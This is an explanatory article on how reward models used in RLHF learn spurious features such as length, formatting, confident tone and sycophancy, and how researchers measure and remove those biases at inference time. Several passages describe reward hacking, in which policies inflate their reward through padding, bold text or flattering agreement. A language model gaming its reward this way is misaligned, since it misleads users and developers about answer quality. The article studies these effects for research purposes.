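# Removing spurious features from reward models at inference time

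## What does a reward model learn from human preferences besides quality?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward, meant to reflect how much people would prefer that answer. Developers of large language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model until its answers suit its users. People cannot rate every answer the language model produces during training, so the reward model scores the answers instead.

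Reward models also learn to give higher scores to spurious features, which are properties that tend to go with preferred answers without making them better, such as length, bold type, a confident tone or agreement with the user. Researchers have tried to remove these features by changing the data, the loss or the architecture and retraining the model, but they have to retrain it again when someone discovers another feature. Inference-time intervention avoids retraining by leaving the trained network unchanged and adjusting its scores or internal activations when it is used. Whether this can work depends on how the spurious features affect the score.

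### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models learn from comparisons between answers. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which labellers read a prompt with two or more answers and choose the one they prefer. This yields triples of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. In some datasets, a language model makes the choice instead of a person.

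A reward model is a language model with a different final layer. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers, the hidden state, for each token at every layer. Normally, a final layer turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. A reward model replaces that layer with a scalar head, a linear layer that multiplies each number in the final hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results to give the score. Any feature of the answer, such as a factual error or a bulleted list, can affect the score only through this sum.

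A formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the labellers' choices. If answers y1 and y2 to the same prompt receive rewards r1 and r2, then

p(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid(r1 − r2), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the rewards for answers y1 and y2 are 1.5 and 0.5, the model predicts that about 73% of labellers would choose y1, because sigmoid(1.5 − 0.5) is about 0.73. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. That loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose y1 and 1.31 if the labeller chose y2, and the update raises the chosen answer's reward relative to the other's. Adding 10 to both rewards would change neither the prediction nor the loss, because only differences in reward predict preferences (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). A bonus for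 some feature therefore matters only when two answers differ in that feature.

### What developers do with the score

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained (the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. The algorithm tries to maximise the reward minus a penalty. The penalty is λ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the model it started from, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved. It is meant to stop the policy from drifting into odd text that happens to score well.

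The second use is labelling. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without running reinforcement learning at all. It raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to a frozen reference model, and lowers that of the rejected one. It still needs pairs, and a reward model can supply them more cheaply than people can. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, took five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts and let a reward model score all of them; the answer with the highest reward became the preferred one and the answer with the lowest the rejected one. (A DPO-trained model can also serve as a reward model itself. The logarithm of the ratio between its probability for an answer and the reference model's is an implicit reward, and some benchmark tables list such models beside those with a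 scalar head.)

In best-of-N, the language model writes N answers, the reward model scores each, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This involves no training of the language model.

Developers now have alternatives to scalar reward models. For mathematics and code, they can often check an answer against a known solution, and for open-ended tasks recent work uses rubrics, lists of explicit criteria that a language model grades one by one, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) sets out. But for learning from human preferences, *Open Rubric System* (2026) still describes the scalar model as the standard reward interface. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) notes that scalar models lead the main benchmarks but give opaque scores that are prone to surface bias.

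### How a companion of quality earns reward

A preference label records which answer won but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calls this causal ambiguity and explains that, because the training objective doesn't specify which aspect of an answer decided the comparison, the network relies on patterns across many similar pairs. If better answers tend to be somewhat longer, because a good explanation takes space, then length predicts the label, and the network can lower its loss by adding a little reward for length. Suppose a reward model could detect only which of two answers is longer, and the longer one won 55.7% of the time in its training data. It would minimize its loss by scoring the longer answer log(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23, higher, even when the extra text added nothing.

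*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied three preference datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of long answers to questions), Stack (technical answers with upvotes as labels) and RLCD (dialogues in which a language model was prompted to write a better and a worse answer). People or labels favoured the longer answer in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs. Although this imbalance is mild, when Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on these data and scored eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. In WebGPT, length was associated with roughly half of the variation in reward among answers to the same question.

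Label imbalance cannot fully explain the correlation, which was still 0.62 on RLCD after the researchers balanced the data by length. They also tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers in each pair over successive passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, meaning that the model had learned hardly anything from them. Where the gap was large, the model mostly favored the longer answer, even when it was confidently wrong. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the model learns disproportionately from a small set of easy pairs in which length predicts the preferred answer. This is plausible, but the evidence is a pattern in the training curves that could have other causes.

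Optimisation then amplifies whatever the reward model has learned. On WebGPT, PPO lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230. To measure how much of the reward gain came with the extra length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into 20-token bins by length and compared the policy before and after training within each bin. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit before training and had little room to grow.

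Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a target length. Simulated annotators, built on commercial language models, preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for PPO with the learned reward. On Stack and RLCD, the length-only reward did one percentage point better than the learned reward. To check whether the simulated annotators simply liked long answers, the researchers also picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model. On WebGPT, these were longer than the length-only policy's answers but won only 48% of comparisons, so training for length changed something besides length. The researchers guess that the KL penalty pushed the policy towards more descriptive writing. The experiment still reflects badly on the reward models, because none of them clearly beat a rule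 that contains no information about content.

These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, which are now dated. Developers have since curated data against length bias, and *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that this sometimes makes a reward model penalise longer answers. A policy can still raise its measured reward without becoming better by the standard the reward stands for, which researchers call reward hacking. Spurious features make this easy, since a model can lengthen an answer without knowing anything more. Best-of-N has a similar problem, because the highest of sixteen scores is more likely than the others to contain an undeserved bonus. If the ranking tracks length, DPO labels drawn from its top and bottom will teach the policy to prefer long answers.

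Length is also hard to classify, because a longer answer may tell the reader more. It is spurious only when the added text contributes nothing useful. Formatting is easier to separate from substance. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compare two answers to why leaves change colour in autumn. One is short and correct. The other has bold phrases and several paragraphs, opens with "Sure!", and attributes the change to an invented "autumn hormone". The open reward model FsfairX scored the false answer at −3.031 and the correct one at −3.047, a small difference but enough to decide which answer is labelled as preferred for DPO.

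Reward models commonly score an answer lower when it expresses uncertainty than when it states the same thing flatly, so a policy can gain reward by sounding sure. They can also reward sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy can't be detected by counting characters or asterisks, because agreement is correct when the user is right. Detecting it requires looking at the prompt and the facts as well as the answer.

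### How to test for it

The most common test of a reward model is its accuracy on pairs of answers where the better one is known. Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench from 2,985 prompts in four main sections: Chat, Chat Hard (trick questions and subtly wrong replies), Safety and Reasoning. A reward model gets a point when it gives the better answer the higher reward, so random guessing scores 50%. A model can score well overall and still rely on a shortcut, such as favoring longer answers. On the part of RewardBench that Shinoda and colleagues used for testing, the reward model FsfairX was right on 95% of pairs whose better answer was longer and 78% of pairs whose better answer was shorter.

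*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, mostly new ones written by real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so chance accuracy falls to 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original. The sixth domain, Ties, contains questions with several equally good answers, such as "name a colour of the rainbow". There, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring some right answers to others.

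Malik and colleagues found that 113 reward models' scores on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with their results in best-of-16 selection, but the link to PPO results was weak. In a smaller experiment with 17 reward models, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, and high-scoring reward models built on a different base from the policy's often failed to improve it. Accuracy on pairs is therefore a decent predictor of how well a reward model will work in best-of-N selection, but a poor one for reinforcement learning.

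The usual measure for the trained language model is AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline. Longer answers can easily inflate the raw win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers rose from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. The paper corrects for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the judge would have preferred the model if both answers had been equally long. With this correction, the same change in prompting moved the win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%,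 and the correlation with Chatbot Arena's human rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction covers only length, so a policy that has learned to overuse bold type keeps any advantage this gives it with the judge.

RM-Bench is the benchmark most directly relevant to spurious features in the reward model itself. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) opens with three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat and the scores that one reward model gave them. A correct description scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the description false, lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a decorative clause to the false version raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

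To measure the effect of style, Liu and colleagues wrote each right and wrong answer in RM-Bench in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. Pairing every right answer with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Easy accuracy is the average over the three comparisons in which the right answer has the richer style, Normal over the three in which both answers share a style, and Hard over the three in which the right answer has the plainer style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model in the original table, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, where random guessing would score 50%.

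Let q be the margin a reward model gives the right answer for its content, and let s be its bonus for the richer style. The model is right on Easy when q + s is above zero, on Normal when q is above zero, and on Hard when q − s is above zero. If s is positive, accuracy falls from Easy to Normal to Hard. A correction that brings s to zero makes all three accuracies equal, so Easy accuracy must drop, because the model loses the points it gained from style. A correction that goes too far makes s negative, so the model prefers plain style. This also lowers Easy accuracy, and it raises Hard accuracy even more. Normal accuracy helps to distinguish the two cases because it doesn't depend on s. Easy and Hard accuracy should move to the Normal level and stop there. If Hard accuracy ends up above Easy accuracy, the bias has changed sign.

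A reward model can penalize rich style with or without a correction for length. In Liu and colleagues' table, the uncorrected SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5% on Easy, 67.6% on Normal and 69.4% on Hard. Shinoda and colleagues applied a length correction based on locally weighted regression to FsfairX, and its score fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on Easy and rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on Hard. Normal barely moved, from 75.7% to 74.1%, and the overall average stayed at 71.3%. Judging by the gap between Easy and Hard, the correction turned a bonus for rich style into a penalty about half as large, which is not visible from the average or the Hard score alone. A simple deduction per character had a smaller effect, with scores of 82.4% on Easy, 77.1% on Normal and 59.6% on Hard. Easy was still the highest score, but the gap between Easy and Hard narrowed.

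Normal is a good but imperfect reference point, because its paired answers share a style but can differ in length. In the chat section, the detailed right answers average 351 tokens and the wrong ones 406, and in the Markdown versions the averages are 423 and 489. A length penalty can raise the score there by a few points without judging content any better, which may explain part of the small rise on Normal under the deduction per character. Scores also vary between papers. Liu and colleagues report 86.5%, 71.3% and 43.3% for FsfairX, several points below Shinoda and colleagues' uncorrected figures on two of the three splits, so before-and-after comparisons are reliable only within one paper.

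## What would it mean to remove a feature's causal effect from a reward?

A simple reward model might give an answer 2 points for being correct and 0.01 points for every word, whatever the words contribute. A wrong answer of 400 words would then score 4.0, and a right answer of 100 words would score 3.0. Removing the effect of length should reverse this ranking. Real reward models have no such readable formula, so a researcher who notices that long answers score higher has to determine separately whether reward correlates with length, whether the reward would change if only the length changed, and whether it should change.

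### Correlation, effect and value

Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and 1 point per 100 words, and that in some dataset 80% of the 400-word answers are correct but only 40% of the 100-word answers are. The long answers then average 5.6 points (1.6 for correctness and 4.0 for length) and the short ones 1.8 (0.8 and 1.0), a gap of 3.8. Length causes only 3.0 of that gap, which is how much a short answer's score would rise if it were padded to 400 words. The other 0.8 arises because the long answers are correct more often. A reward model that rewarded only correctness would still show this gap of 0.8, even though length had no effect on its scores. Subtracting the full 3.8 would therefore also remove reward that the long answers earned by being correct.

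No measurement of the reward model can answer the third question. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter, and leave that judgement to the analyst in each application. One of their examples is a model that predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will get. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which are more helpful. Enthusiasm may also correlate with votes for an unrelated reason, such as books getting warmer reviews than clothes and book buyers voting "helpful" more often. An analyst might well want to keep the first connection and remove the second. The analyst has to make the same kind of judgement about length in a reward model.

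More preference data doesn't necessarily help a learner separate spurious features from real merits. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that hidden variables, some of them spurious, generate each answer, and ask when a learner could recover the non-spurious ones. If the learner can observe a stand-in for the spurious variables, such as length, recovery is possible provided the stand-in influences them strongly enough. Without a stand-in, the proof requires several labellers who respond to different variables, and it fails if any spurious variable sways all of them. If every labeller likes long answers for their own sake, the learner cannot distinguish length from a real merit using the data alone, so somebody has to name the unwanted feature in advance.

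### Direct and indirect effects

In causal inference, an intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside and lets everything downstream respond. Giving patients a drug is an intervention, while comparing people who already take it with people who don't is observation. A mediator is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) describes a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

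Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this idea to language models by giving parts of the network the role of the aspirin. Shinoda and colleagues do the same for reward models. They write the reward as r(x, m(x)), where x is the prompt with its answer and m(x) is the activations that are supposed to carry the spurious feature. x appears twice because it influences the reward both through m and through the rest of the network. In the toy model, m(x) is the word count, and r(x, m) is 2 points for correctness plus 0.01 × m.

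Let x1 be the right answer of 100 words and x2 the wrong answer of 400. The total effect of replacing x2 with x1 is the ordinary difference in reward:

TE = r(x1, m(x1)) − r(x2, m(x2)) = 3.0 − 4.0 = −1.0

The controlled direct effect is the difference that remains when the mediator has the same chosen value m* for both answers. With m* at 250 words,

CDE = r(x1, m*) − r(x2, m*) = 4.5 − 2.5 = 2.0

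and the right answer wins by exactly what correctness is worth. The natural direct effect leaves the mediator at the value it had before the replacement, which here is the wrong answer's own 400 words:

NDE = r(x1, m(x2)) − r(x2, m(x2)) = 6.0 − 4.0 = 2.0

The natural indirect effect is the change in reward from giving the wrong answer the right answer's length signal while keeping everything else about it fixed. This equals r(x2, m(x1)) − r(x2, m(x2)), or 1.0 − 4.0 = −3.0. Adding the direct effect of 2.0 gives the total effect of −1.0.

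As *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts, Robins and Greenland defined the natural direct effect in 1992 under the name "pure direct effect", and Pearl renamed it. Earlier work on linear models did not need to distinguish controlled from natural effects, because the two are equal in those models. They are also equal in the toy model, where a word adds the same amount to the reward of any answer. They can differ when the cause's direct effect depends on the mediator. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only alongside aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because the patient takes no aspirin without treatment, but the controlled direct effect with aspirin is nonzero.

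A reward model could behave similarly. If correctness earned 0.008 points per word instead of a flat 2 points, the right answer's advantage would be 0.8 points with the length signal set to 100 words, 2.0 at 250, 3.2 at 400 and none at zero. The choice of m* therefore affects how much weight correctness gets, and a bad choice can remove the effect of correctness, which the reward model was meant to detect.

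The controlled version is more practical for a reward model because, once m* is fixed, every answer has its own score r(x, m*), which best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning can use directly. Shinoda and colleagues use this version, fixing selected neurons at their median values. The natural version needs a second answer to supply m(x2), so with five candidates the result could depend on which of them serves as the reference. In medicine, the natural version also requires researchers to observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Networks are easier to study because, as Vig and colleagues point out, a researcher can run a network on the same input under any intervention and compare the outputs.

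### When only the feature changes

The direct effects above compare two different answers. Counterfactual invariance concerns a single answer and a version of it that differs only in the unwanted feature. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to a variable Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

where X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and nothing else had changed (strictly, the equation may fail on a set of cases with probability zero). Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply the definition to rewards by requiring r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)), where T is the prompt and answer together. The toy model fails this test, because the right answer scores 3.0 at 100 words and would score 6.0 if someone padded it to 400. With the length signal fixed at 250, both versions score 4.5 and the model passes.

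X(z′) is usually unavailable because nobody has written it. Wang and colleagues note how hard it is to make a 50-word counterpart of a 100-word answer, and instead train the reward model so that its scores have similar distributions across lengths. Under their assumptions about how the data arise, an invariant reward must have the same distribution of scores at every length. But a reward can meet this condition without being invariant. For example, a model could give 1 point to long answers about code and to short answers about anything else, and 0 points to all other answers. If half of the long answers and half of the short ones are about code, both groups have the same distribution of scores, but switching any answer between long and short without changing its topic would change its score.

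Requiring independence can also be too strict. Veitch and colleagues show that the right condition depends on the causal structure of the data. In one of the structures they study, the quality being predicted influences the text, and an invariant predictor only has to be independent of Z among examples of equal quality. If correct answers tend to be longer, a reward that depends only on correctness will correlate with length, as the model with the gap of 0.8 does. Forcing that correlation to zero would discard information about which answers are correct.

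### What an edit takes for granted

Fixing m worked perfectly in the toy model because m was exactly the word count. In a real network, a researcher picks some activations and assumes that they carry the whole bias. Suppose they carry only 20% of the length signal, and the other 80% reaches the reward another way. Each word then still adds 0.008 points, and the edited part adds a constant 0.5. The wrong answer scores 3.2 + 0.5 = 3.7 and the right one 2.0 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 3.3, so the wrong answer still wins. The edited part would have to carry more than a third of the signal to reverse this comparison, and more than two thirds if the wrong answer were 700 words long. An incomplete edit can therefore correct comparisons where the bias is small but fail where it is largest.

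Some biases pass through few components. Vig and colleagues studied gender stereotypes in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads (components that move information between tokens). On one dataset, intervening on 10 heads had as large an effect as intervening on all 144. This is encouraging, but GPT-2 small has only 117 million parameters, and a preference for length may not be as concentrated as a gender stereotype.

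A second assumption is that the edited activations carry no useful information. Suppose the toy model scores two correct answers, giving 3.0 to a 100-word answer that states the result and 5.0 to a 300-word answer that adds the working the user asked for. If the working is worth 0.004 points per extra word to the reader, the longer answer should lead by 0.8 rather than 2.0. If the same signal carries both the useful detail and the padding, fixing it at 250 words gives both answers 4.5. The edit removes the justified 0.8 points along with the excess 1.2, so any small remaining preference, perhaps for a cheerful opening, decides which answer scores higher. This edit would still look successful if it were tested only on padded wrong answers.

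The third assumption concerns how the network responds to activations it doesn't normally produce. Fixing the length signal of a 400-word answer at 250 leaves in place whatever else the network has encoded about a 400-word text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses simple geometry to show how such combinations arise. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Using a median is more cautious than using an extreme value, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting combination occurs naturally.

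Grant and colleagues also examined three common ways of editing activations in real networks, including one based on sparse autoencoders, and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. They call a departure harmless when it doesn't affect the later layers' output, and "pernicious" when it activates previously inactive pathways or changes behaviour in untested situations. They demonstrate pernicious cases only in small synthetic networks, and they say that divergence alone doesn't invalidate a method. Unnatural activations are therefore common after editing, but how often they distort a reward is an open question. Testing an edited reward model on answers unrelated to the bias would detect some of these distortions.

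### Why a correlated neuron need not be a cause

The simplest way to choose which activations to edit is to look for neurons whose activity correlates with the feature. This can go wrong even if the correlation is perfect, because a neuron can track the feature without affecting the reward. Suppose the toy model contains two neurons that both count words, one of which adds 0.01 points per word while later layers don't use the other. Both correlate perfectly with length, so only editing them shows which one affects the scores. Fixing the unused neuron at 250 leaves the scores at 4.0 and 3.0, while fixing the other changes them to 2.5 and 4.5.

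Vig and colleagues raise the same objection to probing classifiers, which are small models that try to predict a property of the text from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. To test whether GPT-2 uses gender information, they gave it the prompt "The nurse said that" and measured the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" as the next word. The ratio was about 0.14, and changing "nurse" to "man" raised it to about 13.1. They then left "nurse" in the prompt and set chosen neurons to the values they take when the word is "man". The resulting change in the ratio is the natural indirect effect through those neurons. A neuron that records gender without influencing the next word would have no such effect.

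The number of points a component contributes to a reward may not predict how the reward changes when that component is edited. A reward model's score is a weighted sum of its final hidden state, which is itself the sum of what each layer's components have added to it, so one can calculate each component's contribution exactly without editing the model. In *reward-lens*, a single-author preprint that introduces a software library, Nadaf (2026) compared these contributions with the results of editing. In two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, he swapped each component's activations between the preferred and rejected answers of about 695 pairs and recomputed the reward. The rank correlation between the contributions and the effects of the swaps averaged −0.256 in Skywork-Reward and −0.027 in ArmoRM. It would be close to 1 if the contributions predicted the effects.

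A component's output is added directly to the final sum, but later layers also take it as input, so changing it can change their outputs too. Nadaf suggests that redundant pathways compensate for whatever an edit removes. His experiment shows that observing a network and editing it can lead to quite different conclusions about which parts matter. It tested contributions to the score, not correlations with a feature such as length, so it doesn't show that neurons chosen by correlation are the wrong ones.

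A change in scores after an edit shows only that the edited neurons influence the reward. Those neurons might encode detail, fluency or something else that correlates with length. Testing whether the edit removed the effect of length itself requires changing the length of answers and measuring how much the reward still changes.

### Measuring the effect by rewriting answers

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a way to do this with a language model that rewrites answers. They define the effect of an attribute, say being long, as an average treatment effect:

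ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

Here X is the prompt, R is the reward, E is the average over cases, and Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of the same answer with and without the attribute that are otherwise identical. The effect on the treated is the average over only the answers that originally had the attribute, and the effect on the untreated is the average over the rest. These effects can differ because shortening long answers may lower their reward by more or less than lengthening short answers raises theirs. In that case, no single deduction per word would be correct for both.

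Language models don't strictly follow an instruction to make a short answer longer "but change *nothing* else". GPT-4o, which the researchers used, also corrects spelling and tidies the prose. Reward models respond to those changes too, so comparing the rewards for the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of length. In one example from their data, ArmoRM gave 0.1167 to an informal forum reply about first-person shooters, written without capital letters. It gave 0.1546 to the longer rewrite, which was in polished English, so length appeared to add 0.038 points.

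RATE adds a second rewrite, which reverses the first. When GPT-4o shortened the polished version again, the result scored 0.1474. Both rewrites are in clean prose, and their scores differ by only 0.007, so about four fifths of the apparent effect of length disappears. The method relies on averages over many answers because single cases are noisy. For example, another short answer, about wrapping things in aluminium foil, scored 0.0786 originally, 0.0954 after expansion and 0.1041 once GPT-4o had shortened it again, which would make length a disadvantage.

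To test RATE, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute whose true effect they knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference to the reward, and added typing errors to the reviews that did. The reward model FsfairX gave one such review, with errors in 30% of its words, a score of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite, starting with a vowel seems to lower the score by 2 points. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the errors and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero. As the researchers added more errors, both the single-rewrite estimate and the plain comparison of averages moved further from zero, while RATE's estimate stayed close to it.

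The cancellation assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their influence on the reward adds to the attribute's influence without interacting with it. Spelling corrections plausibly meet the first condition. Length is a harder case, because a rewriter has to invent material to expand an answer and cut material to shorten one. If the invented material is useful, RATE counts its value as an effect of length.

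When Reber and colleagues applied RATE to leading reward models, it gave much smaller effects of length than the plain comparison of averages. They conclude that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. They also looked at a reward model that the company NCSOFT built to remove several biases of FsfairX, including length. The model improved less on length than the plain comparison suggested, and it may have begun to penalise complexity.

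This contradicts the usual account of length bias, but not what Singhal and colleagues observed when they trained policies. A policy can gain reward by adding content that long answers tend to contain, such as extra examples, even if the word count itself adds little reward. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that RATE measures only the reward model, and that its connection with the behaviour of a trained language model remains unclear. The finding is a bigger problem for corrections that estimate a length bonus from the overall correlation between length and reward. If most of that correlation comes from other differences between long and short answers, subtracting all of it will penalise length.

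The same measurement can check an edit to the activations by comparing the effect of length before and after. In the toy model, expanding an answer from 100 to 400 words adds 3.0 points before any edit. After an edit that captures 20% of the signal, it still adds 2.4 points, which would reveal the failure even to someone who didn't know the formula. The check is affordable, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. Its weak point is the quality of the rewrites, which have no ground truth to compare against. Reber and colleagues had to read samples and adjust their instructions, and some attributes made little sense for some texts. For example, when they asked GPT-4o to reverse the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then reverse it back, it produced a question about folding them so that they are "annoyingly the same size".

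## Can the scores be corrected without looking inside the model?

Score calibration treats the reward model as a black box. It needs only the answers, their scores and a way to measure the unwanted feature. It estimates how much the feature adds to each score and subtracts that amount.

### A fixed price per character

The oldest version, the length penalty, charges every answer the same price per character:

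corrected reward = r − 0.001 × number of characters

If a 1,500-character answer scores 3.0 and a 600-character answer scores 2.4, the deductions are 1.5 and 0.6, so the shorter answer wins, 1.8 to 1.5.

The penalty of 0.001 per character comes from the team that trained FsfairX, and there is no reason it should suit other reward models, because their scores cover very different ranges. Fein and colleagues report that on RewardBench 2, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B's average rewards for chosen and rejected answers were 10.7 points apart, so deducting half a point for 500 extra characters would seldom change the winner. An older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, gave both groups an average of about 0.51, so the same deduction would cancel nearly the whole score.

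The right length penalty also depends on the answers being scored. Huang and colleagues found that 60% of RewardBench pairs differ in length by less than 600 characters, compared with under 40% of the pairs they scored on AlpacaEval, so the same penalty has a larger effect on AlpacaEval. If a reward model already prefers short answers, a length penalty makes that bias worse.

### Estimating the bonus from the scores

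Huang and colleagues estimate the deduction from the scores themselves. They assume that the reward splits into two parts:

r(x) = r\*(x) + b(c(x))

Here x is the prompt with its answer, c(x) is the measured feature (such as length in characters), b is a bonus that depends only on that feature, and r\* is the reward without the bias. The method estimates b at a given length as the average reward of answers of about that length. This assumes that the expected difference in r\* between two answers is zero whatever their lengths, that the data contain enough answers near each length, and that b changes gradually with length.

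The simpler of their two methods, local averaging, subtracts from each answer's reward the average reward of all answers whose length is within d of its own. They set d to the average difference in length between paired answers, and leave a pair uncorrected if it has fewer than ten neighbours within that distance. The table below applies the idea to six invented answers, with d set to 250 characters and without the ten-neighbour rule.

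| Answer | Characters | Reward | After length penalty | After local averaging | After local regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 1.0 | 0.80 | −0.40 | −0.29 |
| B | 300 | 2.0 | 1.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 400 | 1.2 | 0.80 | −0.20 | −0.27 |
| D | 800 | 2.6 | 1.80 | −0.20 | 0.18 |
| E | 900 | 2.4 | 1.50 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| F | 1,000 | 3.4 | 2.40 | 0.60 | 0.19 |

The three short answers are within 250 characters of each other, and their rewards average 1.4. The three long ones average 2.8. Suppose B, a short answer, and E, a long one, respond to the same prompt. E has the higher reward, 2.4 to 2.0, but subtracting each group's average puts B ahead, 0.6 to −0.4. Multiplying every reward by ten would also multiply the averages by ten, so B would still win. Under the length penalty, the same rescaling would put E ahead, 23.1 to 19.7.

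A fixed window is awkward because it has to be narrow enough for the bonus to be nearly constant inside it and wide enough to contain plenty of answers. Huang and colleagues therefore prefer locally weighted regression, which fits a separate straight line around each answer:

1. Choose a fraction f of the data and find that many nearest answers by length, including the answer itself. With f at two thirds, E's four nearest are E, D, F and C.
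2. Give each of them the weight (1 − (distance / largest distance)³)³. C, the furthest at 500 characters, gets a weight of 0, D and F get 0.98, and E gets 1.
3. Fit a line through the weighted points and read off its value at the answer's own length. For E this is 2.80.
4. Subtract that value from the reward, leaving E with −0.40.

For F the line gives 3.21, well above the local average of 2.8, because rewards among the long answers rise as length approaches 1,000 characters. This leaves F with a corrected score of only 0.19. F's own high score causes part of that rise, which is a risk with so few answers. The full method limits the influence of unusual answers by repeating the fit with less weight on those far from the line. B, which is farthest from the line in this example, would have its weight multiplied by about 0.77 in the next round.

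Huang and colleagues calibrated about 300,000 scored answers in 30 seconds on a single CPU, and a few hundred answers were enough to improve accuracy on RewardBench.

### What the RewardBench gains measure

On 33 reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard of August 2024, regression raised the score by 2.93 points on average. Applying the length penalty before the regression raised it by 3.11. In principle the penalty should add nothing, because a local linear fit absorbs any deduction that is linear in length. The difference probably comes from implementation details. With regression alone, five of the 33 models lost accuracy, by at most about one point.

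The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.293 to 0.209 with the penalty and to 0.023 with regression. The 0.023 is weak evidence of debiasing because Huang and colleagues fitted the regression to the same 5,970 answers on which they measured the correlation, and the part of the reward left after a regression on length should hardly correlate with length in any case.

The gain in accuracy is stronger evidence, since the method doesn't use information about which answer is right. But RewardBench favours short answers, so a correction that penalises length can gain points without judging content any better. Huang and colleagues note that always choosing the shorter answer scores 60% on the benchmark and 90% on its Chat Hard section. They also tested multiplying the estimated length bonus by a constant γ before subtracting it. The average gain was largest at γ = 1.4,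 which deducts 40% more than the regression attributes to length.

Another of their tests depends less on this quirk. They used reward models to compare language models' answers with a baseline's, and measured how much a language model's win rate varied when its prompt asked for a normal, detailed or concise answer. With FsfairX as the judge, this variation was 20.2% under the length penalty and 10.1% under regression. With Eurus-RM-7b, on which the penalty had little effect, the figures were 37.8% and 11.8%. Regression makes it harder to win by being wordy, although a detailed answer may sometimes be better.

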